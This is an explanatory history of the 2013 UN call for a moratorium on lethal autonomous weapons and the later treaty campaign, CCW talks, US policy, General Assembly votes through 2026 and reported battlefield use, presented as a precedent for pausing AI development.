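# Calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons and what they show about pausing AI

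## The 2013 United Nations report and the pause it asked for

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law who served the United Nations as an independent expert on unlawful killings, asked every state to halt such weapons, from testing through to use, until governments had agreed on international rules for them. A campaign for a treaty and more than a decade of talks in Geneva followed, but no treaty has resulted. Official requests to pause a technology before its wide use are rare, so this one is a natural precedent for later proposals to pause AI development itself. One such proposal, an open letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.

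### In, on and out of the loop

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called these weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and adopted a definition that both the Pentagon and prominent opponents of the weapons already used. The definition depends on who picks the target. The armed drones of 2013 had a human "in the loop", because someone at a distant screen decided whether to fire. With a human "on the loop", the weapon picks its own targets while a person monitors it and can override it. With humans "out of the loop", it picks and attacks targets on its own. Heyns treated autonomy as a continuum, but noted that people remain in a "wider loop" even at the most autonomous end, since they program the goals and decide whether to switch the weapon on.

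In the middle of the continuum, a human supervisor can veto an attack but may have little control over it. Heyns pointed out that robots often decide in nanoseconds and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. He counted weapons as autonomous in effect when the supervisor had neither the time nor the knowledge to use the veto. An override button therefore does not ensure human control by itself, because control also depends on how long the operator has and what the operator can see.

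He also distinguished autonomous from automatic machines, though neither word implies free will. Automatic machines, such as household appliances, work in structured, predictable settings. Autonomous systems work in open and changing ones, so their actions may be unpredictable, especially when they interact with other autonomous systems.

Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but he listed several weapons that came close. The US Navy's Phalanx detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft. People operated South Korea's guard robots on its northern border, but the robots also had an automatic mode. Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar emitters after launch. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy could do this from the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous under the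 Pentagon's definition, which is essentially the same as Heyns's. If so, a narrow form of what he wanted to pause had already existed for about twenty years.

### What a Special Rapporteur can ask for

Heyns was the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, and he reported to the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. In the year before the report, he exchanged letters with governments, visited Turkey, issued press statements on executions in Iran and elsewhere, and spoke at expert meetings. He needed a government's consent to visit, and his requests to Sri Lanka, Madagascar and Pakistan were still pending. He could not order a state to stop anything; he could only recommend that the Council call on states to stop, and the Council's calls are not binding.

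Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had asked in 2010 for an expert group on robotic weapons and their compliance with human rights and humanitarian law. Heyns repeated that request and also called for a moratorium.

A moratorium halts named activities until a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A pre-emptive ban is permanent, and states adopt it before a weapon is in wide use. Human Rights Watch (2013), an advocacy organisation, wanted a pre-emptive ban. Heyns left the final rule open, which let people who disagreed about it support the same first step. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a new coalition working for a ban, urged states to adopt his moratorium.

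### The argument for acting early

In his main argument, Heyns cited David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the source of the Collingridge dilemma. Before a technology exists, little may be known about its risks, so it is hard to write a good rule. Once it exists, the risks are clearer, but the systems are available and powerful interests may defend them. An arms race makes this problem worse if only some states have the weapon. Heyns concluded that "the current moment may be the best we will have".

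Governments able to build autonomous weapons had said that they did not currently envision using them. Heyns gave these assurances little weight because militaries had changed their minds before. They used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance at first, and ruled out attacks because of the consequences they expected. He added that forecasts influence investment, so a general expectation that autonomous weapons are coming can help bring them about. Moratoria would prevent steps that are hard to reverse while the discussion continued.

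Two examples of abandoned restraint cannot show how often restraint fails, and Heyns's own survey of disarmament law includes some counterevidence. States banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both after decades of use. Late control is evidently possible, at least for some weapons and some states. But those treaties could not undo the harm already done, which is probably the better argument for haste.

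### How the moratorium would have worked

Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states to declare and implement national moratoria. Each government would decide for itself to halt its programme. He proposed no inspectors and no rule making one state's pause depend on another's. He asked states to disclose at least their procedures for reviewing new weapons, including the metrics they use to test robotic systems, and asked developers to write codes of conduct.

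The halt would cover "at least" testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. It would last until states had established "an internationally agreed upon framework" on the future of the weapons. This condition was loose because Heyns did not specify what the framework had to contain. A treaty banning the weapons would have met it and, as worded, so would a permissive set of rules. He set no date and did not say who would judge whether the condition had been met.

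The only deadline in the proposal was for an expert panel. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was to convene specialists in fields from law and robotics to military operations and philosophy, who would review the technology, assess existing law, propose a framework and publish their report within a year. But the panel could meet its deadline without governments agreeing on a framework, so the moratorium could have continued indefinitely. To a state that hoped to have the weapons eventually, such a pause looks much like a ban that other states can prolong by withholding agreement.

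Heyns also placed the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy autonomous weapons. They had to provide "considerable proof" that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances. This is more demanding than the ordinary legal review of new weapons, in which a state examines for itself, in good faith, whether any rule prohibits the weapon. The requirement also seems to conflict with the list of halted activities, which begins with testing, since it is hard to see how a state could prove that a weapon reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians without testing it.

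Heyns left research and development off the list of activities to be paused. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because ten paragraphs earlier he had included "research (basic or applied) and development", immediately before testing, among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict. He never explained it, but his remarks on robotics suggest the reasons. He noted that the field advances in small steps with few clear dividing lines, that the same robot can defuse a roadside bomb or carry a weapon, and that autonomous weapons combine many technologies, most of which have other purposes. He also called the importance of free scientific study "a powerful disincentive to regulate research and development".

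The omission had a drawback, which Heyns partly acknowledged when he warned in the next sentence of "technology creep" that might bring about grave dangers almost unnoticed. That creep could have continued under his moratorium. States would have ended the pause with better components than they had at the start, and they would have been closer to a finished weapon.

The UN press release of 30 May was less clear than the report about what the pause would cover. *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces the release, which opens with a call for "a global pause in the development and deployment" of the weapons. Someone who read only the opening would have thought that Heyns wanted development stopped. His report did not go that far, although the words "at least" left states free to do so. The list of activities further down the release leaves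 out both testing and research.

### Would a halt cost lives?

Heyns described his opponents' case at some length. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman held that autonomous weapons, if properly limited, could make war more humane. Michael Schmitt, another lawyer, had replied to the legal case for a ban. Much of the dispute concerned international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, particularly the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

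Supporters of the weapons compared them with human soldiers, which Heyns conceded "is not always a very high standard". Robots do not kill from revenge or panic, and they do not rape. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only when fired upon. It can also record what it did. Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Some argued that if such machines came to comply with the law better than people, armies might even have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups had said that armies with smart bombs should use those instead of cruder ones. On this view, a pause would also harm civilians whom better weapons would have spared.

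Heyns accepted part of this. He doubted that robots could recognise a soldier who was surrendering, or judge proportionality, which lawyers tie to "common sense" and the standard of a reasonable commander. But he thought a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the laws of war, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He also observed that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people, because governments that risked no soldiers of their own might go to war more readily.

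Heyns's deeper reply does not depend on these empirical points. Even if the weapons obey the law and save lives on average, he argued, one must still ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters. He called this "an overriding consideration" because, if it is wrong, no technical competence can make up for it. The argument rests on the belief that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Delegating the decision to a machine removes that deliberation and the chance of mercy. Heyns feared that a machine calibrated to the legal minimum could not behave better than the law demands, as a soldier may.

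No test result could settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the number of deaths matters most or who decides to kill. The disagreement also makes the moratorium somewhat harder to justify. If delegating the decision is wrong in itself, a ban is the right response and there is little to wait for, but if everything depends on performance, a halt on testing makes it harder to learn how well the weapons perform. Heyns formally left the question to the international process, though he also wrote that machines "should as a result not have life and death powers over humans". The pause makes most sense as an interim measure among people who had not settled that question.

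### Directive 3000.09: "a form of moratorium"?

Heyns believed that the United States had already begun to hold back. In November 2012 its deputy secretary of defense, Ashton Carter, had signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive let three kinds of weapons go through ordinary procurement: semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected; human-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack without targeting people; and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other autonomous weapon twice, first before formal development began and later before the military fielded it. The deputy secretary could waive this review, except for its legal part, in cases of urgent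 military need.

Heyns read the directive as banning development and fielding "unless certain procedures are followed". He called it "a form of moratorium" and hoped it would win support for national moratoria elsewhere. Human Rights Watch described the directive as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, lasting up to ten years.

That reading does not hold up well, because the directive required permission rather than a halt, and nothing in the text makes approval wait for international rules. The ten years came from a routine clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 unless the department reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. Expiry would have removed the special review along with the rest of the directive. The May 2017 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) dropped the clause, in a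 revision that the department described as administrative. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of these weapons. The directive was stricter than Heyns's proposal in one respect, because it required the first approval before formal development, which his proposal did not restrict.

The next revision, in January 2023, kept both approvals and widened the exemptions. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), supervised weapons that attack only equipment can skip the senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, or when they protect a base from a position outside it. The department also added its ethical principles for AI to the directive and set up a working group to support the reviews. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts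 for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) presented the update as a response to advances in AI. A Pentagon official told the publication that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

An approval process could still work as a moratorium if it never approved anything. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no programme had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. Neither possibility shows that the directive held back any weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department would not discuss its reviews under the new version. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no official denial, so the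 absence of reported deployments is weak evidence of restraint too. Congress now requires the secretary of defense to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, and to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the revision but wanted Congress to put human judgement over the use of force into law. Days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process statutory. The draft also urges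 the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

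## From a moratorium to a campaign for a ban, 2013 to 2021

### The Human Rights Council debate

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council. About two dozen delegations spoke on the subject, for up to three minutes each. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) summarizes and transcribes their statements. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her summary is partisan, but readers can check it against the transcripts.

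Only Sierra Leone and Cuba clearly backed the moratorium. Sierra Leone repeated Heyns's recommendation and agreed with it, and Cuba endorsed it in its spoken remarks, though its written statement had left it out. The position of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, which represented 56 states, is less clear. Its statement says that states should establish national moratoria, but it says so in a summary of Heyns's views, and the group then asked him whether moratoria would be enough. Pakistan, speaking for itself, wanted a ban. It argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a weapon once armies have it, and it cited the existing ban on blinding lasers as a model.

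Most other delegations took no position on the moratorium. China thought the matter needed more study. Russia, which later opposed any new rules, warned that lethal autonomous weapons could undermine the international legal order. France said it neither had nor intended to acquire weapons able to fire independently. The United States observed that some weapons it had operated for decades, such as its Aegis and Patriot missile defences, already met Heyns's definition.

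The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) named the United Kingdom as the only state to oppose a moratorium or a ban. In the transcript, however, the British delegate said only that Britain would not support an international ban, because he considered existing law sufficient, and did not mention a moratorium. Britain explicitly refused a moratorium on 17 June, when Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons "but we do not intend to formalise that in a national moratorium".

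Burt gave his reasons in the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). He argued that a robot unable to comply with international humanitarian law would already be illegal, so existing rules should prevent anyone from developing it. He also said that nobody could predict the technology, and that it would be wrong to deny British forces lawful weapons that might protect them. Britain would therefore hold back for as long as the weapons were unlawful or did not exist, which is when holding back requires the least sacrifice.

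Another member, Paul Flynn, asked Burt how autonomous weapons differed from an existing naval weapon that fired without anyone pressing a button. Burt answered that people had set the naval weapon's parameters. But somebody sets the parameters of every weapon, so this test would count very few weapons as autonomous.

The two sides also disagreed about how isolated Britain was. Article 36, a British organisation in the campaign, contrasted Britain's position with those of the United States, France and Germany in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Burt replied that French and American attitudes were very similar to his own, and that many states had expressed no view on a moratorium. The transcripts mostly support him. Britain was unusual in stating its opposition, but few other states asked for a moratorium.

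### No national moratorium

The Council did not act on Heyns's recommendation. The UN Human Rights Council's *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 June, notes his report "with appreciation" and invites states to give "due consideration" to its recommendations. It neither calls for moratoria nor asks for the expert panel he had proposed. Campaigners had expected more because Sweden, which traditionally drafts these resolutions, had promised paragraphs on "the substance of the issue". They took this to mean Heyns's recommendations, but Sweden meant unlawful executions in general.

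Heyns had repeated his call for moratoria two weeks before the resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014), Brazil and Pakistan wanted the Council to stay involved, while Australia, Britain and the United States again said the subject belonged in disarmament forums.

No state appears to have declared a national moratorium in response to the report. The closest equivalents were the French and British statements of intent and the Pentagon's directive. Heyns had warned against relying on assurances like the French and British ones, and the directive predated his report and required permission rather than a halt.

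### Why the campaign wanted a ban

The demand for a ban was older than Heyns's proposal. A small group of non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 to work for a pre-emptive ban, the coalition later told a UN committee (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). It launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, three days before Heyns's report appeared online. Its members had advised him while he was writing the report, and they presented his moratorium as a first step towards a ban. That November, Wareham told a meeting of governments that the coalition, by then 44 organisations in 22 countries, wanted a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban". At the same meeting, a colleague from Human Rights Watch (2013) urged the governments to return in a year and agree on a mandate for negotiations.

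Campaigners doubted that voluntary restraint would last. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) predicted that a government that had paid to develop the weapons would find it difficult to give them up, and would feel compelled to deploy them if its rivals did. It also noted that the Pentagon's policy did not bind the CIA. These are good reasons to prefer a treaty to national policies, but a treaty can be temporary. The case for a permanent one rested on the moral objection to delegating the decision to kill to machines, which Heyns had also raised.

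The founders' experience of campaigning for a ban also shaped the choice. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) pointed out in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* that several of the founding organisations had belonged to the campaign that won the 1997 treaty against landmines, and that Wareham and Jody Williams had been among its leaders.

### The move to Geneva

Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament, brought the report to the attention of government representatives after meeting Heyns in 2013. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, she recalls that arms control officials did not usually read reports by human rights experts and that the discussions needed a "home". The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) became that home. It is a framework treaty to which states add legally binding protocols on particular weapons, and one protocol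 had outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them. "It was a perfect fit, everyone thought," Kane wrote. Brazil and France had suggested the CCW during the May debate, and Burt agreed.

Supporters and opponents of new rules had agreed to use the CCW, but it does not cover policing, which Heyns had wanted to include. It also decides by consensus, whereas the Human Rights Council can pass a resolution by majority. Human Rights Watch cites a UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection", so any one state opposed to new rules can block them.

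The CCW held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016. According to Kane, few delegates knew the subject, and briefings took up much of the time. A speaker from the AI company DeepMind got half an hour and concluded that the journey was not worth it. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes these years as a struggle over definitions, which some states prolonged to justify delay. But support spread for Article 36's earlier proposal that states require "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep real judgement over each use of force. Human Rights Watch (2015) counted nearly two-thirds of government statements in the opening exchange of the 2015 meeting as favouring such control.

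At the end of 2016 the CCW's members replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The group could discuss autonomous weapons and report back, but had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm among other things that international humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Germany called the principles a "politically binding regulation", as Sauer reports, while campaigners found them redundant. Russia saw no need for new law. The members also told the group to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", but the pandemic disrupted its meetings.

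In December 2021 the group could not agree on any recommendations for the CCW's Review Conference, which met the following week. Most members, including the more than 100 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, wanted a binding agreement. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. The conference agreed only that the group should keep considering proposals and elaborating "possible measures", still by consensus. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the campaign, called this "a complete failure, a disaster really". The American representative called it "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

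Support for a treaty did not always mean restraint. Kahn reported that China backed a binding agreement but defined the weapons so narrowly that the agreement would not cover much of what China was developing. Pakistan, an early advocate of a ban, said it needed the weapons to counter India unless a ban covered every country.

### What AI researchers contributed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support the new campaign. He describes this in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2015 he explained autonomy to the CCW meeting in Geneva by comparing the weapons to a chess program. People write the program and press "start", but the program chooses its moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. The comparison is also a reply to Burt's point about parameters,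 since a person can set the rules of a search without knowing whom the machine will find.

Russell was puzzled to hear campaigners, including 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, say that the weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and Britain's defence ministry thought some autonomy was probably already achievable in some scenarios. Russell thought all the components existed by 2015. When he spoke in Geneva again in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled its Kargu attack drone earlier that year, and a UN report later described its use in Libya in 2020. The shorter estimates were evidently closer, at least for simple weapons. The campaigners' long estimate may have helped their opponents dismiss the danger as science fiction.

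Russell also came to see the emphasis on accidental civilian targeting as "a strategic mistake". The letter that recruited him had warned that robots might shoot children holding toy guns. American and British delegates could reply that automation would make attacks more precise, and the debate then became about accuracy. Russell thought this distracted both sides from how the weapons would change war. He described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, which could kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and they could all attack at once because none would need a human supervisor. Accuracy would make such a weapon worse, since an attacker could use it to kill every man of fighting age in a city.

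He hoped this prospect would appeal to governments' self-interest, as a similar argument had when Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. It pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans or the British. Robert Trager, a political scientist who replied to Russell's essay, doubted the analogy. He argued that the major powers could give up biological weapons because their nuclear weapons served the same purpose, while autonomous weapons may come to do things no other technology can. He proposed trying to stop advanced versions from spreading, as states do with nuclear weapons, instead of asking the major powers to renounce them.

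In July 2015 Russell and others published an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which an arms company's chief executive demonstrates tiny killer drones and unknown attackers then use them against university students and members of the US Congress. It premiered at the CCW and soon had millions of views. Russell noticed that stills from the film began to replace pictures of the Terminator in news stories, which was some progress. But in 2022 he conceded that advocacy and public outreach had achieved little.

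By then Russell had also explored a compromise. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark brought supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons together at his house, where they considered banning only small weapons that target people. The idea was modeled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. It would have ruled out swarms but let major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Sharkey told Kahn that this was a fringe view and that larger weapons worried campaigners just as much. Russell admitted that agreeing to a size limit would in effect mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

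### The comparison with blinding lasers and landmines

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign struggled partly because it had copied its strategy too closely from earlier successful campaigns. They compared it with the efforts against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how campaigners framed the issue, whom they mobilised and lobbied, and which institution they chose. Sauer was a sympathetic critic, as he belongs to an organisation that co-founded the campaign.

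Opponents of blinding lasers had a simple message, because everyone can imagine losing their sight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and worked mainly by persuading governments. The United States went from opposing a ban to supporting one, and adopted a national policy of not using the weapons. In October 1995 the CCW's members agreed on a protocol that covered only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide munitions.

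Landmines were a harder case, because armies had used them for generations and considered them legal and useful. Campaigners published casualty figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies cast doubt on the mines' military value. The United States declared a moratorium on exports, and Belgium adopted the first national ban. When the CCW's members agreed only on weak restrictions, Canada led negotiations outside the UN. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could decide. The participating states finished the treaty in 14 months, without China, India or Russia. A national moratorium did precede a ban, but it covered only exports, and the harm from mines was already plain.

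By May 2020 the coalition against autonomous weapons had grown to 160 organisations in 66 countries. Rosert and Sauer found little wrong with its lobbying. Their main objection was that campaigners treated the weapons as a category, like landmines. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It can vary from one task to the next, and an inspector may be unable to tell from the outside whether a person or a computer selects the targets. It also doesn't cause a characteristic injury, like blindness or a lost limb, that campaigners could show to the public. It may not even break the existing rules, because an autonomous weapon could come to distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as a remotely operated one.

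They recommended that campaigners stress human dignity more than indiscriminate killing, because the objection to delegating the decision to kill holds however good the technology becomes. They also wanted the campaign to seek a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control, which would apply to any weapon, instead of a ban on a category that nobody could define. Finally, they advised the campaign to stay in the CCW and press for majority voting, which the convention permits, though its members customarily decide by consensus. Only 30 CCW members then supported a ban, and no influential state had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines.

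The advice on dignity was partly a matter of emphasis, since the campaign had already told the Human Rights Council in May 2013 that "the central question" was whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong. Rosert and Sauer agreed with Russell that the focus on accidents was a mistake, but Russell drew the opposite lesson because he doubted that moral arguments alone would sway the governments that mattered. Neither approach had won over those governments by 2021.

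The campaign did move towards a positive obligation. Rosert and Sauer noted that the campaign's 2019 treaty outline had begun to adopt the idea, and by 2022 Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. This only partly answers the objection about categories. As Horowitz and Macdonald had warned, states that cannot agree on what "autonomous" means may disagree just as much about "meaningful".

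Campaigners rejected the advice to stay in the CCW. Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all came about because states left forums that required consensus. Its case had become stronger since 2020, because it now counted more than 70 states in favour of a new treaty, though not all wanted a complete ban. Majority voting in the CCW also looks unrealistic, since the states that benefit from the veto would have to accept losing it.

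Better tactics might not have been enough. Rosert and Sauer compared an unfinished campaign with two that succeeded, but the weapons differed in military value as well as in how campaigners presented them. Horowitz and Macdonald considered military value potentially the most important difference. By the 1990s newer technologies could do most of what landmines did, whereas autonomous weapons were expected to react faster than people and to keep working when an enemy jammed their communications. A treaty outside the CCW would bind only the states that joined it, and the states developing these weapons had the most reason to stay out.

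## Majority votes, weapons in use and a blocked treaty, 2022 to 2026

### Four votes at the General Assembly

After the CCW conference of 2021 failed, governments that wanted a treaty took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states can vote and none has a veto. Austria led the group behind the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, and the Assembly has adopted another every year since. These resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding. But the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so a large vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons is a mild threat to move negotiations out of the CCW in Geneva.

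Drafts go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
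| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The best comparison for the 2026 committee vote is the 2025 committee vote, in which Stop Killer Robots (2025), as the campaign now calls itself, counted 156 states in favour. Support rose slightly between the two. In 2026, Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in voting no, and China abstained.

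The American switch coincided with a change of administration, but the resolutions had also become more demanding, and the votes alone cannot show which change mattered more to Washington. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on CCW members to finish the outline of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the 2026 draft asked them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

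The 163 votes don't mean that 163 governments want a treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules but not legally binding ones. Support for something firmer was smaller but growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and 66 of those states belonged to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count of states in favour of a binding agreement during the November conference. That last figure measures agreement with a goal, while the earlier ones measure readiness to start from a particular text, so the three don't form a clear trend.

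### Prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest

By this time few governments were discussing a total ban. The main proposal came from the ICRC, which in 2021 had recommended prohibiting two groups of autonomous weapons and restricting all others. The first prohibition would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, for instance because the software changes how it works after activation. A user who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. The second would cover weapons that target people. For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wanted limits on what they may target, how long and over what area they may operate, and their use where civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

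This proposal avoids some of the problems with banning a whole category. A ship could keep a system that shoots down missiles, because its targets are not people and few civilians are near a warship at sea. Armies would give up less, which should make agreement easier. But objects and people are not always separate targets, since a drone that recognises and destroys tanks also kills their crews. States would also still have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much.

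In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. By November 2026 states had not begun negotiating it.

The proposal has no end condition, because its prohibitions would be permanent. Heyns's idea of a halt that lasts until states agree on rules has mostly dropped out of the debate. The clearest exception is the Holy See, a member of the CCW, whose diplomats have asked for a moratorium on developing and using the weapons while states negotiate a binding treaty. This goes further than Heyns's proposal, which did not cover development, and its end condition is stricter, since voluntary guidelines would not satisfy it. Most campaigners put their effort into the treaty itself. A moratorium would have needed the consent of the same military powers, so it was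 not obviously easier to obtain.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members told the Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UN, 2025), but left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under a Dutch chair. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it "an important step", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

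The group had at least produced a working description of the weapons. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The final version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The article also describes the measures in the group's report. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

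These measures resemble the restrictions the ICRC wanted but do not include the prohibitions it proposed. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of international humanitarian law. It said a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

### How far the weapons were in use

The best-known claim that autonomous weapons were used in battle is also one of the weakest. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating troops in 2020 with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish attack drone. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Some news outlets took this to be the first time a machine had killed a person on its own.

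The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it offered no evidence that the drones had operated in an autonomous mode during the attacks. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator had to select the target. STM had an interest in saying so, but it had also advertised the drone's autonomous features, so its statement is weak evidence either way. The panel's report is decent evidence that a drone with some autonomous capability was in Libya, but poor evidence that it killed anyone autonomously.

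The war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want autonomy, since jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar described Ukrainian software that locks on to a target the pilot picks on the screen, then flies the drone the last stretch even if the signal drops. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%, but found no full autonomy on the battlefield at that point. Such a drone would fall outside the experts' description, because a person has chosen both the target and when to attack it.

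In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency belongs to one side in the war, and a drone's hardware doesn't reveal whether its makers had switched the function on for a given attack, since the difference between an autonomous drone and a supervised one can be a software setting. By November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances", but there had been no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Such drones have probably seen limited use, in addition to the much older weapons that hunt radar emitters, but the evidence is too weak for confident claims either way.

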